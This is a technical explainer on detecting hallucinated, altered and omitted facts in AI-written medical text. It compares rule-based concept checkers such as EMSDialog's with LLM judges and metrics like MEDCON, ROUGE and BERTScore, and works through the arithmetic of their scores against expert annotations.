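# Catching invented and missing clinical facts in AI-written medical text: rule-based checkers and LLM judges

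## What the checkers look for and how they are scored

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a lot of medical text. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Other systems summarise patient records, draft replies to patients' messages, or generate synthetic clinical dialogues for research. Any of this text can include things that nobody said or recorded, or leave out things that matter. A clinician usually reads the draft before it enters the record, but reading takes time and people miss errors, so developers have built software to do part of the checking. Some checkers compare medical terms using fixed rules, and others use another LLM to assess the text.

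### Three errors in one note

Take an invented consultation. A 58-year-old woman tells her GP that she has had a cough for three weeks and gets breathless on the stairs. She has had no fever. She takes 5 mg of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, once a day, and penicillin brought her out in a rash when she was a child. The GP listens to her chest, remarks on crackles at the base of the right lung, and orders a chest X-ray and a course of the antibiotic doxycycline. An AI scribe turns the recording into this note:

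> 58-year-old woman. Three-week cough with exertional dyspnoea, no fever. Takes ramipril 10 mg daily. Crackles at right lung base. Heart sounds normal. Plan: chest X-ray, doxycycline.

The transcript is the source text, which the note was written from and is checked against. Nobody in the transcript mentioned the heart, so "Heart sounds normal" is a **hallucinated fact**, a clinical statement in the generated text that the source does not support. The ramipril dose is an **altered fact**, one that the source contains but the note records wrongly. The reaction to penicillin is an **omission**, a clinically relevant fact that the source establishes and the generated text leaves out. This omission does no harm today because doxycycline is not a penicillin, but the next doctor to open the record may prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

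Under these definitions, a statement counts as hallucinated if the transcript doesn't support it, even if it is true. The GP may have listened to the heart without saying so, but the sentence would still count as a hallucinated fact because a checker can only compare it with the transcript.

Studies define these errors differently. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" for any text the source does not support. One of their four subtypes, negation, covers notes that contradict a clinically relevant fact, which makes it close to the altered-fact category. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* treats inaccuracy, hallucination and omission as separate categories.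 A wrong dose can therefore count towards the "hallucination rate" in one study and not in another.

The text used for comparison also varies. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which covers discharge instructions for patients, defines both hallucination and omission against a reference text rather than everything known about the patient. This definition can count a correct detail as a hallucination if the reference leaves it out, and it doesn't count a fact missing from both texts as an omission.

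### Two directions of checking

A checker can test "Heart sounds normal" by searching the transcript for support. It can't catch the missing penicillin reaction this way because, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, "an omission leaves no text to point at". (Fox works at Composo, which runs its own LLM judge in production.) To find the omission, the checker has to identify in the transcript what the note should contain, then look for each item in the note.

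Asgari and colleagues had doctors do this by hand. Two reviewers checked whether the transcript contained evidence for each of the 12,999 note sentences. They then went through the 49,590 transcript sentences, checking whether each was clinically relevant and, if so, whether the note included it. Only the second pass required a judgement of relevance. A good summary deliberately leaves out most of what people say in a consultation, so an omission counts as an error only once someone has decided that the missing information matters.

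Comparing a transcript and its note line by line does not solve the problem. *AbsenceBench* (2025), a general test of whether language models notice deleted content, gives the model an original document and a shortened copy and asks for the missing pieces. Simple heuristics can solve that task because the remaining text is unchanged. A clinical note rewords and compresses nearly everything, so a line-by-line comparison would mark almost all of the transcript as missing.

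Participants in a February 2025 workshop held by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, argued that missing information can do as much harm as a hallucination, or more, when the clinician doesn't know that anything is missing. Their view is reported in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists both missing critical information and incorrect information as clinical hazards. A developer can reduce hallucinations by making a system hold back whenever it is unsure, but the system then leaves more out. A checker that looks only for hallucinations would miss these omissions and would pass even a blank page.

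### Rule-based checkers and LLM judges

A **rule-based checker** extracts clinical concepts, such as symptoms, drugs and procedures, from the source and the note, then compares the two sets by fixed rules. A concept that appears only in the note is a possible hallucinated fact, and one that appears only in the source is a possible omission. The same input always gives the same result, and every flag identifies a specific concept that a person can look up.

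An **LLM judge** is a language model prompted to look for problems in a note, usually with the source included in the prompt. It can return a yes/no verdict, a score, or a written critique. It can handle paraphrases that a dictionary lookup would miss, but its answer may change from one run to the next, and a score alone doesn't show which fact is wrong.

Many systems combine rules with language models. *EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) generates synthetic ambulance dialogues, checks their medical concepts by rule and uses an LLM judge to criticise their style. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Amazon, describes several methods in which a language model first breaks text into **atomic facts**, statements small enough to be true or false on their own. For example, "Patient is a 35-year-old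 male with hypertension" becomes three facts: the age, the sex and the diagnosis. One of these methods then compares the facts using simple arithmetic.

### Matching concepts: codes, extraction and embeddings

Comparing concepts by rule is difficult because one concept can have many names. The standard resource for matching these names is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains. Its core, the Metathesaurus, merges existing medical vocabularies, including SNOMED CT for general clinical terms and RxNorm for medications on the US market. Each meaning gets one code, a concept unique identifier, which is the letter C followed by seven digits. NLM's *Unique Identifiers in the Metathesaurus* gives the example of C0018681 for headache. NLM's *The Metathesaurus* shows "AF", "AFib" and "Atrial fibrillation (disorder)", each from a different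 vocabulary, under a single concept. The May 2026 release holds about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026).

A concept extractor (clinical named entity recognition) finds the words in a text that name clinical concepts, and often maps each concept to its code. From the invented note it might return cough, exertional dyspnoea, fever, ramipril, crackles, chest X-ray and doxycycline. The patient had no fever, so an extractor that ignores the "no" records a denied symptom as present. If it returns "ramipril" without the dose, the two texts appear to match even though the dose has changed.

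The transcript is harder still because, as BN and colleagues point out, consultation transcripts tend to use lay language where the notes use medical terms. "Breathless on the stairs" may match no vocabulary entry, or a different one from "exertional dyspnoea".

Embeddings are one way to address that problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or phrase. A model trained on a large body of text produces these lists so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is **cosine similarity**, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

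Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives these values:

- "breathless on the stairs": (6, 3, 2)
- "exertional dyspnoea": (1, 2, 2)
- "wrist pain": (2, −2, 1)

To compare the first two phrases, we multiply their numbers position by position and add the results: 6×1 + 3×2 + 2×2 = 16. We then divide by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers: √49 = 7 and √9 = 3. The similarity is 16 / (7×3), or about 0.76. The same calculation for "breathless on the stairs" and "wrist pain" gives 8/21, or about 0.38.

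Two phrases count as the same fact if their similarity score reaches a chosen cut-off. Ge and colleagues require at least 0.8, while BN and colleagues chose 0.75 after trying values on held-out data. "Breathless on the stairs" and "exertional dyspnoea", which score 0.76, would fail the first test and pass the second. However, the two groups use different embedding models, so the same score may not mean the same thing in both, and the higher cut-off is not necessarily stricter. If the pair fails to match, the checker reports two errors in a correct note, with "breathless on the stairs" as an omission and "exertional dyspnoea" as a hallucinated fact.

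Lowering the cut-off accepts such pairs but also accepts worse ones, because phrases with similar meanings can differ clinically. For example, "ramipril 5 mg" and "ramipril 10 mg" appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings are likely to be close together.

### Scoring a checker

Suppose people have identified which notes in a test set contain an error. The **detection rate**, also called recall or, in medical testing, sensitivity, is the share of those notes that the checker flags. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of error-free notes that it flags. Judging a checker requires both rates, because one that flags every note has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

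Checkers that return a score need a rule for turning it into a flag. Fox and colleagues set their rule before the test. When a judge scores each note once from 0 to 10, they count a score of 7 or below as a flag. Raising this threshold flags more flawed notes but also more sound ones. They call detection "usable" only if the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and the false-alarm rate is 10% or lower.

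The clinician who has to follow up the flags cares most about **precision**, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes contain an error, and a checker flags 80% of the flawed notes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 80 flawed notes and 90 sound ones, so 80 of its 170 flags are correct, a precision of 47%. It also misses 20 flawed notes.

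Here is the same checker with nothing changed but the number of flawed notes:

| Flawed notes per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 313 | 250 | 69 | 78% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The row with 313 is based on *One note in three*, in which Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) verified at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. The last row represents a test set in which half the notes are flawed. Precision measured on such a set is a poor estimate of precision in a clinic where errors are rarer.

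Two further measures don't require choosing a cut-off. **AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that the checker ranks a random flawed note as worse than a random sound one. Suppose a judge gives two flawed notes scores of 4 and 7, and three sound notes 6, 8 and 9. The flawed note scores lower in five of the six possible flawed-sound pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

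**Paired discrimination** is the share of pairs in which a flawed note scores lower than its twin, the same note without the flaw, with ties counting as half. A judge that gives 9 out of 10 to everything ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. This is an easier test than AUC because both notes come from the same consultation, so differences in length or complexity largely cancel out. In a clinic there is no twin to compare against, so Fox and colleagues treat the number as a ceiling on what a judge could do and report it alongside detection and false alarms on single notes.

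Published scores can be misleading if the reader doesn't check what was counted and what "precision" means. A checker that finds one of three errors in a single flawed note has caught 100% of flawed notes but 33% of errors. If the score counts only flagged notes, a judge can get credit for flagging a flawed note even when it picked the wrong fact. Some researchers also use "precision" to describe the generated text instead of the checker. Ge and colleagues, for example, use concept-level precision to mean the share of concepts in a dialogue that match the patient record. A high value reflects well on the dialogue but doesn't show how often the checker's flags are correct.

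### Planted and natural errors

All these measures need an answer key, and one of the two ways to get one is to plant errors. BN and colleagues take a consultation transcript and its summary, and remove every mention of a chosen fact from the transcript. If they remove the knee pain, "knee pain" in the unchanged summary becomes a hallucinated fact. Fox and colleagues edit the note instead, deleting a fact to create an omission, or adding or changing one to create a hallucination. With either method, the researcher knows what is wrong and where, can produce as many examples of a rare error as the test needs, and can use the unedited version as the twin.

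The alternative is to let a model write notes and have experts search them for natural errors. BN and colleagues built a second dataset this way, in which clinical scribes sorted the statements in model-written summaries into hallucinations, inferences, misunderstandings and statements with no factual error. Natural errors are the ones clinics face, and they are often messier than planted ones. For example, a note may include a reasonable guess that the doctor never voiced, or attribute a symptom to the patient when it was the patient's husband who had it. But experts miss some errors too. An error that no expert found is left out of the detection rate, and if the checker flags it, the flag counts as a false alarm.

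## A rule-based concept checker for synthetic ambulance dialogues

The Concept Checker in EMSDialog is a useful first case because Ge and colleagues separately measured the concept extractor, the language model that writes the text, and the rule that compares concepts. It works in the opposite direction from a checker for an AI scribe, checking a generated conversation against a written ambulance report. The team, at the University of Virginia, wanted training data for software that suggests a diagnosis as it follows an ambulance crew's conversation. They had only 149 real dialogues, so they used the language model Qwen3-32B to generate more from 4,414 de-identified reports from a US ambulance agency, covering 43 diagnoses.

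Omissions are easier to define when the dialogue is generated from the report. Ge and colleagues require every clinical concept in the report to appear in the dialogue. Any missing concept is an error, so the checker doesn't need the judgement of relevance that a visit note calls for.

### Extracting the concepts

An ambulance report combines fixed fields, such as current medications, allergies and vital signs, with the medic's free-text narrative. Ge and colleagues read the fields with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text of a predictable shape, such as two numbers separated by a slash for a blood pressure. They use the same method to find the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. A score of 8 or below means coma, so the dialogue has to start with airway, breathing and circulation instead of questions to the patient.

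The narrative has no predictable structure, so checking it requires a concept extractor. Ge and colleagues use medspaCy, an open-source toolkit for clinical text introduced in *Launching into clinical space with medspaCy* (Eyre, Chapman and colleagues, 2021). They combine it with QuickUMLS, which searches text for names listed in the UMLS.

QuickUMLS accepts near matches as well as exact ones. According to the documentation for medspaCy's version, it looks by default at stretches of up to five words or symbols and accepts a UMLS name if the similarity is at least 0.7. The default measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct pieces two strings share divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two together. A sample sentence in the documentation misspells "diarrhea" as "diarrrhea". If we cut the words into three-letter pieces, the correct spelling has six and the misspelling has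 the same six plus "rrr", so the similarity is 6/7, or 0.86, and the misspelled word still matches.

This tolerance helps with misspellings, but not with lay phrases such as "I can't get any air in" for dyspnoea.

To reduce noise, Ge and colleagues keep only matches from selected UMLS categories, which they list in an appendix. These include symptoms, findings, diseases, injuries, procedures, drugs and devices, but none covers body parts, positions such as left and right, times, or family members.

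### Matching the two lists

The checker runs the same extractor on the report and the generated dialogue to get a list of concepts from each. It first pairs concepts with identical wording. It then embeds the remaining concepts and pairs those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Unpaired report concepts count as missing, and unpaired dialogue concepts count as hallucinated.

In a made-up example, the report reads, "68-year-old man with chest pain for 30 minutes. Denies dyspnoea. History of hypertension. Aspirin 324 mg given." From this, the extractor returns chest pain, dyspnoea, hypertension and aspirin. In the draft dialogue, the patient mentions his chest pain, his wife says he has high blood pressure and was vomiting earlier, and a medic gives him aspirin. From the dialogue, the extractor returns chest pain, high blood pressure, vomiting and aspirin.

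"Chest pain" and "aspirin" match exactly. If "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" score, for example, 0.88, they match at the embedding step. The checker labels the unmatched concepts "dyspnoea" as missing and "vomiting" as hallucinated.

The UMLS lists "high blood pressure" as a name for hypertension, so comparing codes would have matched the pair without embeddings. As Ge and colleagues describe it, however, the checker compares the wording and then the embeddings, and doesn't use the codes.

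The embeddings come from GatorTron, a model that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe in *A large language model for electronic health records*. They trained it on more than 90 billion words, over 82 billion of them from de-identified clinical notes at the University of Florida's health system. It learned by filling in words hidden from the text. This teaches a model which words fit a clinical context, but the task doesn't make 0.8 the boundary between the same fact and a different one. GatorTron did well on a sentence-similarity test, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.89 with the reference scores, but only after further training on labelled examples. Ge and colleagues don't mention any such training for their checker.

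### Feedback and repetition

Ge and colleagues use the checker to correct text during generation. A language model acting as planner receives the report, the permitted order of topics and the extractor's list of concepts, and is told to include every concept on the list. It writes a plan that quotes evidence from the report for each item. The checker returns any missing or hallucinated concepts, and the planner revises the plan until none remain. A second model role, the generator, then converts the plan into spoken turns under the same checks.

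A separate topic-flow checker uses a table of which topics may follow which. It flags a turn that breaks the order or introduces a topic that isn't in the table.

Finally, a refiner rewrites the dialogue to sound more natural. At this stage, an LLM judge also criticises the style. Refinement stops when all the checks pass or after five rounds. Ge and colleagues chose five because the earlier stages needed 4.3 rounds on average to clear their concept and topic errors.

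In the invented case, the checker would flag dyspnoea as missing and vomiting as hallucinated. The model should remove the vomiting. To add the dyspnoea, it could have a medic ask about shortness of breath and the patient answer no, which agrees with the report, or it could have the patient complain of shortness of breath, which contradicts the report. Either version clears the flag if the words match, but the second would replace the omission of a denied symptom with a false statement.

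### Tests on 43 reports

Ge and colleagues annotated 43 cases by hand for the error analysis, one per diagnosis. Rare conditions therefore count as much as common ones, although the full collection has 547 cases of respiratory distress and only 7 of allergic reaction.

| Component and test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor, compared with human annotation | 74.26% | 62.29% |
| Plan written in one pass, compared with the report | 98.41% | 71.68% |
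| Concept Checker, planted hallucinated concepts | 81.52% | 86.00% |
| Concept Checker, planted missing concepts | 83.74% | 85.23% |

The extractor is the weakest component. It misses about 38% of the concepts the annotators found, and about a quarter of the concepts it returns are wrong.

For the one-pass test, the researchers gave the language model the human-annotated concepts, so extraction errors could not affect the result. They then annotated its plan by hand. Omission was a much bigger problem than invention at this stage. 98.41% of the plan's concepts came from the report (its precision), but the plan left out about 28% of the report's concepts.

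To test the checker itself, the researchers took the concepts that the extractor had found in each report and made a corrupted version. They deleted some concepts, inserted spurious ones and replaced others with wrong alternatives, so that each report had 10 hallucinated and 10 missing concepts. The checker compared the original with the corrupted version. On average, it found 8.6 of the hallucinated concepts, with about two false flags, and 8.5 of the missing ones, with about 1.7 false flags.

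The embedding step can explain some of the misses. If a replacement concept has a similarity score of 0.8 or more with the original, the checker pairs them and flags neither the missing concept nor the hallucinated one.

The false flags are harder to explain. If the checker had compared the original list of concepts with an edited copy, only the planted errors would have differed, so it would have flagged nothing else. The researchers may have edited the report and run the extractor again, or their answer key may have left out some substitutions. Their description fits either explanation.

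Either way, the test mainly measures how well the checker matches concepts. The researchers deleted only concepts that the extractor had already found, so the test contains no omissions of concepts that the extractor had missed in the report. Both versions were also ambulance reports written in the same clinical language, whereas in normal use the checker has to compare a report with speech.

Each test plan also contained 10 planted hallucinated concepts, far more than real plans do. If a plan had only one and the checker still raised two false flags, about 30% of its hallucination flags would be correct, compared with 82% in the test.

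### How extraction errors spread

The checker flags an omission only if the extractor finds the concept in the report and the matching step correctly finds no match for it in the dialogue. If these steps were independent, the checker would catch about 53% of missing concepts at the measured rates (0.62 × 0.85), compared with 85% in its own test.

The 53% is an illustration, since Ge and colleagues did not measure the whole chain. Their 62% covers reports and generated text together, so the true figure would be higher if the extractor does better on reports, where the language is closer to the vocabulary. A similar calculation for hallucinated concepts also gives about 53% (0.62 × 0.86), but there the extractor has to find the concept in the dialogue, where people use everyday words.

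Extraction errors also cause false alarms. Suppose the report says "dyspnoea" and the patient says "I can't get any air in". The dialogue has kept the fact, but if the extractor finds it only in the report, the checker flags it as missing. If the extractor misses an unusual abbreviation in the report but finds the full term in the dialogue, the checker flags the term as hallucinated.

Suppose a concept is correctly present in both texts and the extractor has a 62% chance of finding it in each, independently. It would find the concept in both texts 38% of the time, in neither 14% of the time, and in exactly one 47% of the time, so nearly half of the correct concepts would set off a false flag. The real rate should be well below that, because the extractor usually treats the same word the same way in both texts and a long dialogue may mention a concept several times. But the risk rises as the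 wording of the two texts differs more, and the style rules for EMSDialog increase that difference. Patients and bystanders must not use specialised terms or give doses. Ge and colleagues also want behaviour acted out, so that a "combative" patient shouts or resists instead of being described as combative.

Extraction errors can also reach the text through the planner's concept list. If the extractor wrongly returns a concept, the planner is instructed to include it. If the extractor misses a concept, the planner may still find it in the report, but the checker won't detect the omission if the planner leaves it out.

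### Negation, dose, side, time and person

Even perfect extraction of concept names would leave many altered facts undetected. In each of these invented pairs, the dialogue changes the meaning while the central term stays the same:

| Report | Dialogue | Concept in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Denies chest pain | "I've got chest pain." | chest pain |
| Aspirin 324 mg given | "That's 81 milligrams of aspirin." | aspirin |
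| Left wrist fracture | "Looks like a wrist fracture on the right." | wrist fracture |
| Seizure two years ago | "He had a seizure just now." | seizure |
| Wife has diabetes | "I have diabetes." | diabetes |

If the extractor returns only the term in the last column, all five pairs match exactly. The checker never calculates a cosine similarity for them, so raising the cut-off would not change the result.

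The appendix on extraction lists UMLS categories but describes no step for negation. The documentation for the toolkit, medspaCy, lists a separate component called ConText that detects negation and uncertainty, but Ge and colleagues don't mention using it. ConText looks for trigger phrases such as "no evidence of" and, as *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (2022) explains, by default treats medical terms in the rest of the sentence as negated. For ConText to affect the results, they would also have needed to change the matching rule, which compares only the concepts' wording and embeddings. A label marking "chest pain" as denied has no effect unless the checker compares that label too.

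Dialogue adds another difficulty because people name symptoms when they ask about them. If a medic asks "Any chest pain?" and the patient says no, the extractor can still find "chest pain" in the text. Under the style rules, medics should ask open questions and avoid specific guesses such as "Do you have hypertension?", which happens to limit this problem.

The extractor may sometimes return a longer phrase that includes the detail, such as a UMLS name that specifies a side of the body. Exact matching then fails because the two phrases differ, and the checker relies on embedding similarity instead. Evidence from outside medicine suggests that this is a weak safeguard. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a program meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same thing. All 56 meaning-changing edits in the test had a cosine similarity between 0.832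 and 0.9997, so a cut-off of 0.8 would have passed every one. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96. Changes to a quantity or unit were among the hardest to detect.

Frias compared whole sentences, using small test sets and other embedding models, so these scores don't apply directly to short concepts embedded with GatorTron. The two strongest models separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90 when both shared similar amounts of wording with the original. A fixed cut-off was still a problem because the best value changed with how many words the two texts shared.

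Embeddings can still help find candidate matches. The checker in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) uses cosine similarity only to pick the closest statement in the patient record, then applies a separate rule for negation.

### Refining and scoring with the same extractor

Ge and colleagues use the same extractor to correct the dialogues and to score them, which makes the evaluation circular. Revisions could raise the score by switching to words the extractor recognises, without making the dialogue more accurate. Errors that the extractor can't detect would remain after revision and would not lower the score.

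The researchers also had human annotations for the 43 cases as a check. The extractor's scores below cover all the dialogues, while the human scores cover only the 43 cases. NoteChat is an earlier dialogue generator that the researchers adapted with ambulance examples. EMSDialog, NoteChat and the prompt-based methods all used Qwen3-32B.

| Method | Precision / recall by extractor | Precision / recall by humans |
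|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 71.32% / 55.88% | 67.69% / 64.71% |
| Prompt with an example, reasoning steps and rules | 78.23% / 61.77% | 74.91% / 68.56% |
| NoteChat | 85.63% / 68.40% | 80.12% / 74.21% |
| EMSDialog | 93.70% / 73.72% | 91.06% / 82.80% |

In these rows, and for the two other prompting methods that Ge and colleagues tested, the extractor gave higher precision and lower recall than the humans did. Missed concepts could explain both differences. If the extractor misses an invented fact phrased in everyday language, the dialogue looks more precise than it is. If it misses a correct fact phrased that way, recall looks worse than it is, as Ge and colleagues point out.

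The human scores also suggest that the improvement is real. EMSDialog beats NoteChat by 8.1 percentage points in precision and 5.3 in recall when scored by the extractor, and by 10.9 and 8.6 points when scored by people. If the revisions had only moved the wording closer to the extractor's vocabulary, the lead should have shrunk under human scoring.

This comparison covers the whole pipeline, so the researchers also ran ablations, removing components to isolate the effect of the Concept Checker. Using all the checkers improved precision by 5.7% and recall by 15.6% compared with using none. The Concept Checker alone reached 94.27% precision and 73.17% recall, almost the same as the full set, while the style checker alone reached 89.93% and 68.28%. But all of these scores come from the extractor, so the circularity remains.

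Two other ablation results don't depend on the extractor. The first is groundedness, the share of utterances whose medical content the report supports, as assessed by an LLM judge. It was 92.88% with only the Concept Checker and 81.14% with only the topic-flow checker. The judges in the main evaluation, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B, are much older than the strongest models of December 2026 and agreed only moderately with the human expert on groundedness. For the second result, Ge and colleagues trained small diagnosis models on the synthetic dialogues and tested the models on 60 real ambulance dialogues. Among the versions with a single checker, the one with the Concept Checker produced the best training data.

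By the human count, the finished dialogues were still missing about 17% of the report's concepts, even though the planner and generator could not move on while the checker reported a missing concept. The extractor probably never found some of these concepts in the report. Others may have disappeared during the final rewriting, which stops after five rounds even if errors remain.

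## Entity-matching scores compared with experts in visit notes and radiology reports

Ge and colleagues scored whole dialogues with the same concept matching that they used to correct them. Developers of note-writing systems use a similar score to compare systems. They count the clinical concepts that a generated note shares with a clinician's reference note for the same visit, and report the average over a test set. The score is repeatable and takes little effort to compute. But it can substitute for expert review only if it falls when experts find hallucinated facts and omissions, and several groups have measured how closely it tracks those findings.

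### Concept precision, recall and F1

Suppose the GP in the invented cough consultation also wrote a note by hand, and a concept extractor finds eight concepts in it: cough, exertional dyspnoea, fever, ramipril, penicillin allergy, crackles, chest X-ray and doxycycline. It also finds eight in the AI scribe's note, which omits the allergy but adds heart sounds, so the two notes share seven concepts.

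**Concept precision** is the share of the generated note's concepts that also appear in the reference, here 7/8. **Concept recall** is the share of the reference's concepts that appear in the generated note, also 7/8. **F1** is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.875. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system needs both to be high to score well. A note with the single word "cough" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.125, giving an F1 of 0.22.

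The doubled ramipril dose still costs the scribe nothing.

MEDCON is an entity-matching score for visit notes. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) follows its procedure. QuickUMLS, the search tool that Ge and colleagues also used, finds the UMLS codes in both notes. The program keeps codes from clinically relevant groups such as anatomy, drugs and disorders, then calculates precision, recall and F1. Comparing codes matches listed synonyms, but MEDCON still depends on the extractor and doesn't distinguish a reported symptom from a denied one.

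### Scores that compare words

Most papers on note generation also report word-overlap scores that use no medical knowledge. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest run of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with gaps. BLEU measures how many of the generated text's word sequences also appear in the reference, and penalises texts that are shorter than the reference.

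BERTScore gives every word an embedding that depends on its context, then computes the cosine similarity between each word in the generated text and each word in the reference. Recall is the average of the best match for each reference word, and precision is the average of the best match for each generated word.

Word-overlap metrics can score a wrong statement above a correct one. If the reference note says "Takes ramipril 5 mg daily", the incorrect "Takes ramipril 10 mg daily" contains four of its five words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.80. The correct paraphrase "Ramipril 5 mg once a day" contains only three, for a recall of 0.60. The paraphrase should score better under BERTScore because "daily" and "day" have similar embeddings, but "5" and "10" probably do too, so the wrong dose may also score well.

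### Correlations with expert counts in seven datasets

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed comparison for visit notes in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft Health AI, tested 21 metrics on seven datasets, using some data from an in-house collection of notes.

For three of the datasets, annotators split the generated text and the reference into individual facts and compared the two, consulting the source conversation when needed. They counted correct facts, hallucinated facts, omissions of critical medical facts, and incorrect facts such as a miscopied dose, which this report calls altered facts. The other four datasets contain separate sections of notes, and for these the annotators highlighted wrong phrases and marked where something was missing.

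Ben Abacha and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between each metric and the error rates. A perfect metric would reach −1, because its score would fall at a constant rate as errors rose. The next table shows results for five of the metrics on the three fact-annotated datasets: MTS-Dialog (400 short sections of notes), Consult-Facts (54 longer notes) and MEDIQA-RRS (182 radiology summaries).

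| Metric | MTS-Dialog: omissions | MTS-Dialog: hallucinations | Consult-Facts: omissions | Consult-Facts: hallucinations | MEDIQA-RRS: omissions | MEDIQA-RRS: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | −0.60 | 0.02 | −0.84 | −0.39 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.06 | −0.16 | −0.46 | −0.73 | −0.30 | −0.39 |
| BERTScore recall | −0.71 | 0.02 | −0.85 | −0.37 | −0.73 | −0.21 |
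| MedBARTScore | −0.27 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.67 | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| MIST (UMLS concepts) | −0.51 | 0.08 | −0.44 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.10 |

MIST, the concept-matching metric, extracts UMLS concepts from both texts and compares them using embeddings trained on the relations between UMLS entries. Its scores tracked omissions less closely than plain word overlap did on all three datasets, and they barely reflected hallucinations. The weak result on hallucinations is partly due to MIST's recall-oriented design. It looks for each reference concept in the generated note, so an invented concept doesn't lower the score. MEDCON, which was not among the 21 metrics, penalises additions through its precision, so these results can't be assumed to apply to it.

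The word-based scores show the same split, with recall tracking omissions and precision doing better on hallucinations. On MTS-Dialog, BERTScore recall alone would give a developer a fair guide to what the system leaves out but no guide to what it makes up. The best metric for hallucinations there was MedBARTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how probable one text is given another and gives medical words extra weight. Its correlation of −0.46 with hallucination rates accounts for about a fifth of their variation (0.46² = 0.21).

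The high figures for Consult-Facts are somewhat suspect. The dataset has only 54 notes, and the reference notes in its source collection began as drafts from summarisation models, which Ben Abacha and colleagues say makes word overlap more likely. The larger datasets from the same collection gave much weaker results. On 3,397 sections covering the history of the patient's illness, no metric did better than −0.30 for hallucinations or −0.23 for omissions. MIST reached −0.07 and −0.05.

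The experts' counts are noisy too. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators always agree, was only 0.29 and 0.26 for omissions in the two agreement checks. This disagreement limits how closely any metric can correlate with the counts. At least the in-house notes also came from older technology, since a 2020 model wrote them. The ranking of metrics also varies between studies. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite an earlier test on 57 mock consultations in which one of the best metrics was Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other.

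### Correctness, completeness and length

Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) tested newer text in *Clinical Text Summarization*. Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and progress notes with summaries by human experts, and scored them for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The researchers calculated rank correlations between these scores and several metrics, including MEDCON.

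BERTScore and MEDCON correlated best with correctness. BLEU correlated best with completeness and worst with conciseness, which is odd for a score that rewards generated word sequences that appear in the reference. Van Veen and colleagues suggest this is because longer summaries avoid BLEU's brevity penalty and have more words that could overlap with the reference.

BLEU penalizes short text heavily. When the generated text has fewer words (c) than the reference (r), BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). Against a 40-word reference, a 20-word summary keeps 37% of its score, a 30-word summary keeps 72%, and a 40-word summary keeps all of it. A longer summary also has more room for the facts a physician wants. BLEU and the completeness score can therefore rise together even if BLEU detects no missing facts.

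The best of these correlations were only about 0.2, which when squared means they account for about 4% of the variation in the physicians' rankings. MEDCON may be the better choice for correctness, but its score is a poor predictor of whether a physician would find a particular summary correct.

Part of the problem is the standard of comparison. The metrics reward similarity to a human summary, and the physicians preferred the human summary in only 19% of comparisons. They preferred GPT-4's in 36% and judged it no worse in the other 45%. When a model corrects an expert's mistake, its score goes down. (Errors in reference notes come up again in the controlled test of omissions.)

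### Ranking systems is easier than checking notes

Entity matching looks far better in some recent results. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes one team's entry in a challenge that ranked note-writing systems by Concept F1, a score for matching keywords and entities. The organisers also had an LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B, break each note into atomic claims and check them against the transcript. Across 21 submissions, Concept F1 had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the judge's faithfulness score and −0.93 with its hallucination rate.

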